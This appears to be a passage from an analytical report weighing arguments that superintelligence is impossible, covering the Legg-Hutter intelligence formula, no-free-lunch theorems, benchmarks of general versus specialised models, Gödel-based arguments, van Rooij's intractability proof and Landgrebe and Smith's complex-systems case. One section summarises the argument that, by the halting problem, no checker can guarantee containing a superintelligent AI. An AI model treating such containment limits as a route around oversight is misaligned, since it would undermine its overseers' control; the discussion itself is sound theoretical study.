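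Kelly's animals are in the same position as A and B. Perhaps nobody can rank a parrot against an octopus, but it may still be possible to rank other pairs.

A single person is also easy to beat, since hardly anyone is good at both theorems and contracts. For superintelligence, the human column should hold the best person's mark on each task. Those marks are harder to beat, but the arithmetic is the same.

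### A formula for intelligence

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing scale. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom later worked at Google DeepMind, collected dozens of definitions by psychologists and others and took the common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

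- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action in light of what has happened so far, including a program or a person pressing keys.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
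- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the formula needs a chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.

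Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on any intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

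The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learner that repeats whatever has earned reward before would score higher. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score.

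The formula is not much use for comparing humans with machines, though. No program can calculate *K* exactly, so Legg and Veness had to work on approximations in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) before anyone could build a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, for example, but no test that can confirm that a given sequence meets it. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't establish how people would score. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses.

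The choice of reference machine causes deeper trouble. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, but the weights halve with every bit, so a change of 20 bits can make an environment count about a million times more or less. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing forever. A contrived reference machine can give that environment 99.9% of the total weight. Agents that happen to start with the right action then score above 0.999 out of 1, and all others score below 0.001. By choosing the machine, Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score almost to zero or make an agent that does nothing score almost as high as possible.

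"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", which is very nearly Kaplan's phrase. Hutter co-wrote the paper and had helped invent the measure. The reference machines in these proofs are certainly contrived, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural, so there is no agreed way to allow only natural ones. One proposal is to require a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

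Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, however much more intelligent it is. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is a computable environment that leads both of them to that point, then rewards whatever the first agent does and punishes everything else. Another computable environment favours the second agent in the same way.

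The proof depends on environments designed only to reward one agent's particular choice. The best student would fail an exam question that gave full marks only for a blank answer, but that wouldn't show that students can't differ in ability. Dominance is useful only for a limited list of tasks, chosen because somebody cares about them. Bostrom's definition already includes such a limit in the phrase "domains of interest".

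### Where the comparison stays vague

If Kelly and Kaplan are right that intelligence has no universal scale, it makes no sense to say that a machine is a thousand times smarter than Einstein, or to mark the exact point on a line where human intelligence ends. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse also becomes doubtful, because a distance between minds requires a scale. His restatement in terms of specific abilities avoids the problem.

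The definition by tasks mostly withstands this objection. Its "nearly all" allows a few losses, so it doesn't quite require dominance. Suppose a machine beats the best humans at 995 tasks out of 1,000 and loses the other five by the same margin. For humans to come out ahead overall, those five tasks would have to count, on average, about 200 times as much as the others. Somebody could defend that weighting if the five included something like running a country, but they would need an argument about those tasks, beyond the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. Being better at a few tasks also need not give humans much control, just as squirrels' skill at finding acorns gives them little control over the forest.

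It also wouldn't matter much if intelligence were a collection of separate tricks with no common core. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond to this view in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI. They answer that a machine that had mastered all our tricks would still be dangerous.

The list of tasks is still vague. Counting to 1,000 requires deciding where one task stops and the next begins, and a person could make the machine look better by splitting software into a hundred tasks, or worse by doing the same to negotiation. "Greatly" and "nearly all" have no exact thresholds either. A machine like B, far ahead at most things and well behind at one that many people value, could count as superintelligent on one reasonable list and not on another. Anyone drafting a law would have to deal with such cases. But a machine that greatly outperformed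 the best people at everything on both lists would clearly count as superintelligent.

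## The claim that no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence

Someone can accept task-by-task comparisons between people and machines and still think no single system could win nearly all of them. The usual argument for this comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, results from the 1990s about programs that learn or search. All such programs perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

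Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the theorems among results that limit AI, "especially the super-intelligent one". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses them to argue that there is no "distribution-independent notion" of general learning, so nobody can call a learner general without first specifying the problems it will face. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and conclude that specialised systems will outperform general ones.

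### What the theorems state

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version for learning. An unknown function *f* gives a label to each of a finite set of inputs. A learner sees the labels of some inputs, the training data *d*, and guesses the rest. Let Φ be its error on the inputs it hasn't seen. If every possible *f* is equally likely, then for any two learners *A* and *B* the expected errors are equal:

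E(Φ | *d*, *A*) = E(Φ | *d*, *B*).

With two possible labels, both sides equal one half, so no learner beats a coin toss. The theorem covers only inputs that the learner has not already seen, and it counts each guess as either right or wrong. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that some learners have an advantage under other scoring rules, such as squared error.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. Here *f* gives each point in a finite set one of finitely many values, and an algorithm *a* checks points one at a time, looking for the highest value, say. After checking *m* different points it has a list of values, *y*. For any two algorithms and any list,

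Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), summed over every possible *f*.

Any score that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that always climbs towards higher values will, on average, check no fewer points before finding the highest one than one that walks downhill or picks points at random. The theorem does not cover running time.

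### A case with eight functions

A small example shows why the learning theorem is true. Each of three inputs has the label 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third.

| Labels | "Same as the last label" | "Opposite of the last label" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | right | wrong |
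| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |

Both rules are right on exactly four of the eight functions, and so are all the other possible rules, of which there are 16 in total. This is because the functions come in pairs that agree on the first two labels and differ on the third. For example, if the first two labels are 0 and 1, any prediction of the third is right for one of 010 and 011 and wrong for the other.

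Now suppose the label never changes more than once along the row, which removes 010 and 101. "Same" is right on four of the remaining six functions and "opposite" on only two. This is consistent with the theorem because "same" is wrong on both removed functions, which exactly cancels its lead on the other six. But those two errors don't matter if the removed functions never come up.

The other two can still be possible. If each of the six has probability *p* and each of the other two has probability *q*, "same" is right with probability 4*p* and "opposite" with probability 2*p* + 2*q*. "Same" is therefore the better rule whenever *p* is even slightly larger than *q*, while the theorem covers the case where they are equal.

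### Whether real problems are a uniform draw

If every function is equally likely, the labels a learner has seen give it no information about the next one, whether it has seen two or two million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, point out that averaging uniformly over functions amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learning methods are equally good.

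Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss exactly when all search algorithms perform equally well. If the functions in a set are equally likely, this happens if and only if shuffling the inputs of any function in the set gives another function in the set. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Shuffling the boxes leaves the same three possibilities, and every order of opening them takes two tries on average. If the prize is never in the middle box, someone who leaves that box until last needs only 1.5 tries on average. Igel and Toussaint report that problems of practical interest are unlikely to meet the condition. The theorems also mostly fail for functions on the real numbers, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).

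Wolpert and Macready wrote that the problems a practitioner faces certainly aren't drawn uniformly, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms. But Wolpert thinks critics dismiss the theorems too quickly when they reply that the world isn't uniform, because a non-uniform world could favour either algorithm. In the example with eight functions, "opposite" is the better rule if *q* is larger than *p*. The algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible distributions, so preferring one requires an assumption about which problems are likely.

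That is correct, and it is close to David Hume's question of why the past should be any guide to the future. But it doesn't help rule out superintelligence. If it were a reason to expect learning machines to fail, it would be an equally good reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, or to doubt any forecast that AI will stall. The theorems would imply impossibility only if real problems were drawn uniformly, or nearly so, from all possible problems, and Wolpert and Macready reject that premise.

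A weaker result holds without any uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say, roughly, that for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. This means no such learner is best at everything, but a superintelligence would only have to outperform people.

### Humans fall under the same theorems

The theorems apply to any rule for turning data into guesses, whether it runs on a chip or in a brain. Humans are not exempt because evolution has already fitted our brains to the world, since evolution is a kind of learning too, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows with a toy model.

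Ebtekar and colleagues describe a model with 19 inputs and 19 labels, in which the correct label for each input is the input itself. Each creature is born with a fixed function from inputs to labels, all functions are equally common, and a creature that gives a wrong answer dies. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. On day four the input is new, and only one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, the same as if they had guessed. Selection can't produce good guessers unless good ways of guessing were more common than others at the start. The researchers think good ways of guessing were more common on Earth, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which compute simple functions more often than complicated ones.

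If the theorems ruled out broad ability in machines, they would also rule it out in people, who would then do no better than chance at medicine or plumbing. People do much better than chance, so the problems they face must have some structure that a learner can use, and a machine would face the same problems. A superintelligent machine and a person would still tie on average over all possible functions, but the functions on which the machine did worse could all be ones without any useful pattern, which nobody will ever need to learn.

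Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this, since they deny that human intelligence is general. But if human ability is narrow, a machine needs to master less to exceed it.

### Finite energy and unlimited tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of resources. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy *E* evenly over *N* tasks spends *E*/*N* on each, which approaches zero as *N* grows. A system that spends the same energy on a finite list of tasks should do better on that list.

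This is a separate argument, because the no-free-lunch theorems don't involve energy. Even with unlimited energy, all algorithms would still perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

The argument works against a system that must be good at infinitely many unrelated tasks. But it assumes that nothing learned for one task is of any use for another. Suppose the system instead spends an amount *g* on skills that help everywhere, such as reading and arithmetic, and divides only the rest. Each task then benefits from

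*g* + (*E* − *g*)/*N*,

which approaches *g* as *N* grows, not zero. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. They add that it can also hurt, an effect known as negative transfer, when tasks compete for the same capacity in the network. How much real tasks have in common is something researchers have to find out by experiment.

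A superintelligence doesn't need to do infinitely many tasks either, since people do only a finite number. Even in Legg and Hutter's formula, which covers every computable environment, a finite number of environments have almost all the total weight.

Goldfeder and colleagues also give evidence for specialisation that doesn't depend on infinity. An organism with traits suited to many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, improved dramatically by concentrating on that task. They conclude that a system with one job can typically improve more than one that must divide its capacity among several.

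This is plausible for a fixed budget, but a general system that thousands of industries will pay for can attract far more money and computing power than a program for one industry.

A single system can also contain specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some large models already send each query to specialised subsets of their parameters. A general system could also train a new specialist when needed, or use an existing one as a tool, as biologists do with AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues would count this as a success for specialisation, but then the dispute is about how to build the machine rather than what it could do.

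### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one method of learning can suit many real problems because real data are mostly simple and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns.

Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so data are simple if a short program can produce them. Data drawn uniformly at random are rarely simple in this sense. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−*k*), so at most one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in ordinary datasets, most sets of labels shrank far below the length that random labels would need.

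In one of several tests of the networks' preferences, they took tables of data on subjects such as advert clicks and airline delays and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They gave these images to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels had no particular connection, so the assumptions built into the networks were wrong for this data. The networks still predicted well on rows they hadn't seen. A mathematical bound based on the simplicity of what the networks had learned accounted for most of this success.

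In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i*, with *i* counting up from 0, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula behind it got longer, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

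To check whether GPT-3 had picked up this preference from human writing, the researchers also looked at untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random settings. These also produced simple, repetitive strings of 0s and 1s more often than a uniform draw would, and training made the preference stronger.

The team also tried to replace the human expert who chooses a suitable network for each job. A small image network called GoogLeNet does well on small datasets, and a larger one, ViT, does well on large datasets. A combination of the two that gave more weight to GoogLeNet's answers unless ViT's fit the data better did well on both. The team also calculated that if a program chose the best of 100 million models by testing each on the same 20,000 examples, the winner's error on new examples would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. That supports the idea of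 one system that holds many specialist models and picks the right one.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about which assumptions to build into a model. That goes a little too far, because the theorems explain why a learner needs some assumption. Wolpert objects that arguments from short programs assume a distribution that favours short programs. This is a fair point about proof, but Goldblum and colleagues also measured the preference for short programs in real datasets and networks. They tested a limited range of data, and what counts as a short program depends partly on the programming language. They also acknowledge that standard language models can't carry out some simple algorithms, because the models do only a limited amount of computation on each input.

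Their results are mainly about methods of learning. If engineers train the same kind of network once on proteins and once on laundry, they get two specialized systems. The results don't settle whether one trained system can do both jobs well.

### General and specialised models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of that question mostly compare general language models with models that have had extra training in one field, usually medicine.

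The largest general models often outscore specialized ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on medical cases, OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning about experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science models averaged 25.0%. One of the four, Intern-S2 Preview, beat several mid-range general models with 29.0%.

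Specialists do better when compared with similar models. In *LitBench* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small language model on papers from a single field and another on papers from unrelated fields, and the first did better on every task. In *Medmarks* (2026), medical models beat the general models they were built from on most datasets. One medical model narrowly lost to a newer general model on one part of the test, with a win rate of 0.552 against 0.559, but won on the other part by 0.476 to 0.413.

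Extra medical training doesn't always make a model better than a closely related general one. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) paired medical models with general ones to test how well they judge medical papers, and found a significant difference in only one pair. In *MedMeta* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma wrote better conclusions than its general counterpart Gemma when both worked from memory, but there was no significant difference when both had source material to read.

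The evidence on tools that doctors use is disputed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, highest. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites two papers on how such tools compare with general models. According to their titles, one found that general models outperform the specialised tools on medical benchmarks, and the other argues that limited benchmarks constrain that conclusion.

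The choice of test can affect an AI system's score more than whether the system is specialised or general. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers AI that tries to break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Reported success rates for specialised AI systems were 60–96% on their own tests. For general ones, they were 74–92% on purpose-built tests but only 15–24% on a shared one. Since the two kinds rarely take the same test, these figures can't show which is better overall.

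The results suggest that extra training in one field often helps a model of a given size, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but that a larger or newer general model can match the specialized one. The medical specialists are themselves general models with further training, so they are weak evidence that the best medical AI has to be a separate kind of system. The *Medmarks* researchers expect that the same medical training would further improve the best general models.

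## Claims that logic or mathematics rules it out

The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a machine that beats people at the things people do, but some critics think other mathematics does. The oldest of their arguments comes from logic, a recent one comes from the theory of hard computing problems, and the most ambitious comes from the study of complex systems.

### Gödel and the human mathematician

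J. R. Lucas based his 1961 argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, in which every proof starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules, so that a machine could check it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent formal system *F* that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence *G* about whole numbers that amounts to "*F* does not prove this sentence".

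*G* is the statement that *F* has no proof of *G*. If *F* proved *G*, anyone could check the proof, and *F* could also prove that the proof exists. *F* would then have proved both *G* and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore never proves *G*, which means *G* is true.

Lucas reasoned that any computer doing mathematics is a formal system, and so has a sentence *G* that it can't prove. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this *G* is true. Since this holds for every machine, Lucas concluded that no machine can equal a human mind. Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books and concluded that brains must do something no algorithm can.

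The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can usually prove this conditional itself. To assert *G*, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. That may be safe to assume for a simple textbook system. But if *F* captured everything that a human mathematician would ever accept, nobody would know that it was consistent, because mathematicians may accept claims that contradict each other. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

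Gödel also proved that a consistent *F* can't prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's mind were an enormous formal system, the mathematician would have the same limit as the machine. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with a sentence that means roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

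Penrose's argument supports only the conclusion that mathematicians don't find truths by an algorithm they know to be sound. They might still use one that sometimes goes wrong, or one too complicated for them to recognise as their own. Penrose finds both options implausible, but the first looks like a fair description of people. It also fits language models, which make mistakes and don't restrict themselves to what follows from a fixed list of axioms.

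*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* makes a newer version of the argument, using Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of branching diagrams. The paper claims that computers can't construct the proof, and so arguably can't understand it, though it accepts that a computer can check a proof in set theory. That concession undermines the claim, because a program that can check proofs can also find them by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would eventually find the proof, and the claim was about what computers can't do at all. The paper also points out that people can step outside a logical system and define a new one. A program can do a version of this by adding *G* to its axioms. The enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its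 own, but the program can repeat the step.

Even if Lucas were right that people will always be better than machines at recognising a special class of true sentences, a machine could still greatly outperform people at nearly everything else.

### Undecidable questions about programs

Some theorems raised in the same discussions concern what anyone can prove about a machine rather than what the machine can do. The best known is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem, and computer scientists describe such questions as undecidable.

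*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses Turing's result to prove that no program can determine, for any given program, whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that first runs another program *T* on an input *I*, in isolation, and afterwards harms people. This program does harm only if *T* stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether *T* stops, for any *T* and any *I*. Turing proved that no program can do that.

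Alfonseca and colleagues assume in their proof that a superintelligent machine exists, and they conclude that nobody could guarantee to contain it, which a campaigner for a ban could use as an argument. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to many other properties of programs, to suggest that people might not even know when superintelligence had arrived. Fox disputes this step, finding that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained, so deciding this for an arbitrary machine may be logically possible.

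On either view, superintelligence remains possible. The halting problem is undecidable, but that doesn't prevent programs from stopping. People can also settle particular cases of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, the record holder among programs with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty rivals were unresolved. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled the remaining cases and proved that the record stands.

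Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude only that theorems like these rule out a 100% guarantee of security. In their survey of impossibility results, they assume that intelligent, goal-achieving behaviour is computable.

### A proof about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't claim that logic forbids a machine from thinking as people do. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They claim instead to have proved mathematically that nobody could find the right program by learning from data within a realistic time, which this report calls practical impossibility.

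The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors. Ingenia can use any method of learning, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. The problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits.
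- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*.
- *D* is the distribution from which Ingenia draws as many examples of situations and human behaviours as time allows.
- *K* is the maximum length of the program.

Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

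The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be acceptable, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them right, and situations are 1,000 bits long, a margin of 1/*n* requires the program to be right 50.1% of the time. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

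The proof that this is intractable uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies example inputs, each labelled yes or no, and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

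Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Anyone could give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the first case holds, and if not, the second does. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently too. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning is as well.

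They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy traces the error to a change in the meaning of *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, so the proof doesn't show that learning human behaviour is as hard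 as solving Perfect-vs-Chance. It does establish that no efficient method can learn every distribution that can be efficiently sampled, but computer scientists have accepted results like that for decades.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things computers can already do. It doesn't depend on any facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no computer can learn to recognise what the photographs show. Computers learned to do this years ago. The proof would also rule out learning to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial.

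Van Rooij and colleagues did restrict *D* in one way, by requiring that a computer can sample from it efficiently, and Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij treated this as significant. That requirement is too weak, because it still allows a distribution in which people routinely produce meaningless strings, or one in which behaviour comes from a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* repeats the theorem but doesn't discuss the objection.

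One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. When they use pen and paper, the written steps may give a learner the information it needs. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key that is missing from the data, no machine can learn to predict the result. No other person can either, so the machine is at no disadvantage.

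The theorem's low bar is also a problem for its supporters, because a system only has to beat chance by a small margin. Almost no random string of a hundred characters is an English sentence, let alone a sensible reply to a question, so a chatbot whose replies are usually grammatical and on topic is already far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that careful tests expose differences from human behaviour. They do, but a system can differ from humans in these ways and still beat chance.

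### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

Proofs of this kind show that any efficient method will fail in the worst case, on some examples that may never come up in practice. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of overlooking this to a familiar one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a logical formula. SAT is hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each clause of the formula mentions at most two variables, so anyone who claims that a particular formula is intractable has to examine that formula.

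Training neural networks is a good example. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest about a network with only three artificial neurons, two hidden and one for output. Deciding whether any settings of this network classify every example in a labelled list correctly is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable settings. They can tolerate some mistakes and add neurons when three aren't enough, and nobody chose their data to make training hard.

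*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) makes the same point about AI that searches for mathematical proofs. The search might be hopeless if the theorems were picked uniformly at random or chosen to be the hardest. It is much easier when they reuse familiar definitions and patterns of proof, as the theorems mathematicians care about tend to do.

Accepting approximate answers isn't enough to escape van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because Ingenia already needs only a very poor approximation. The real problem escapes the theorem, as it does the no-free-lunch theorems, because it has structure, such as grammar or the rules of chess. Guerzhoy acknowledges not having proved that this structure makes human behaviour learnable, but van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof doesn't show that it is unlearnable.

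### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the most sustained case that AGI is impossible. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible too. They set out the case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and published a second edition in 2025. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), their October 2026 reply to opponents, describes AGI as "mathematically impossible".

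They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems. A complex system in their sense evolves, stays away from equilibrium, and behaves in ways that depend on its context. Its parts interact in ways that depend on one another, and several forces act on it at once. It also has no stable phase space, so there is no fixed set of possible states for a model to cover. A human being in a natural and social environment is complex in this sense, while a machine with millions of parts can be merely complicated.

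Their argument then goes like this:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce what human intelligence does.

They think faster chips wouldn't help, because we lack a model of the brain to run on them. They think a partial model wouldn't help either, because intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to work, and they point out that mental illness and drugs impair people by disturbing only part of it. That is evidence about how brains fail, but it doesn't show that a differently designed machine would need an equivalent for every part of the brain.

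### Ergodicity and the gamble

The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Someone who rolls one fair die a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who each roll one die. For a quantity *X* that changes over time,

lim (1/*T*) ∫ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*], as *T* goes to infinity, with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

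The left side is the average along one history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic for *X* if the average along one history never settles on a value, or settles on one that depends on where that history started and what happened in it.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is

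½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long run a gambler gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, a gambler who starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about $13,150, while the median gambler has 52 cents. About 86% of gamblers have lost money, and a few with enormous winnings account for the average.

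The example shows that an average over many people can be very misleading about what will happen to one of them, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. The gambler's wealth is non-ergodic, yet a short calculation gives the figures for 100 rounds. A computer given data from enough rounds could also infer the rule, because the same fair coin determines the multiplier in every round, however much the wealth changes.

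Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this. They write that their example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because such systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to model. But then the lack of patterns makes prediction impossible, and the argument no longer depends on ergodicity. Whether human life lacks recurrent patterns is a factual question, and it obviously has many.

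### From the gamble to training data

The link to machine learning is a standard assumption about data. Engineers train a model *f* by reducing its average error on *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is the right answer and *ℓ* measures how wrong the model's answer is. They hope that this figure will be close to the expected error on future cases. If the future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and there are enough examples for the kind of model, statistical theory supports that hope. If they come from a different distribution, a model can do very well in training and badly afterwards.

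Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so the distribution of the training data will always differ from that of later behaviour. Because intelligent behaviour keeps changing, they say, nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of it, and low error in training "provides no guarantee as to future performance".

This is right about guarantees, and the lack of one is a serious problem for anyone who relies on AI in new circumstances. But a model can still succeed without a guarantee. Two distributions can differ only slightly, or in ways that don't matter. Next year's emails, for example, will contain new names and topics but will mostly use this year's grammar. Developers can also retrain a model or give it a description of the new situation to respond to.

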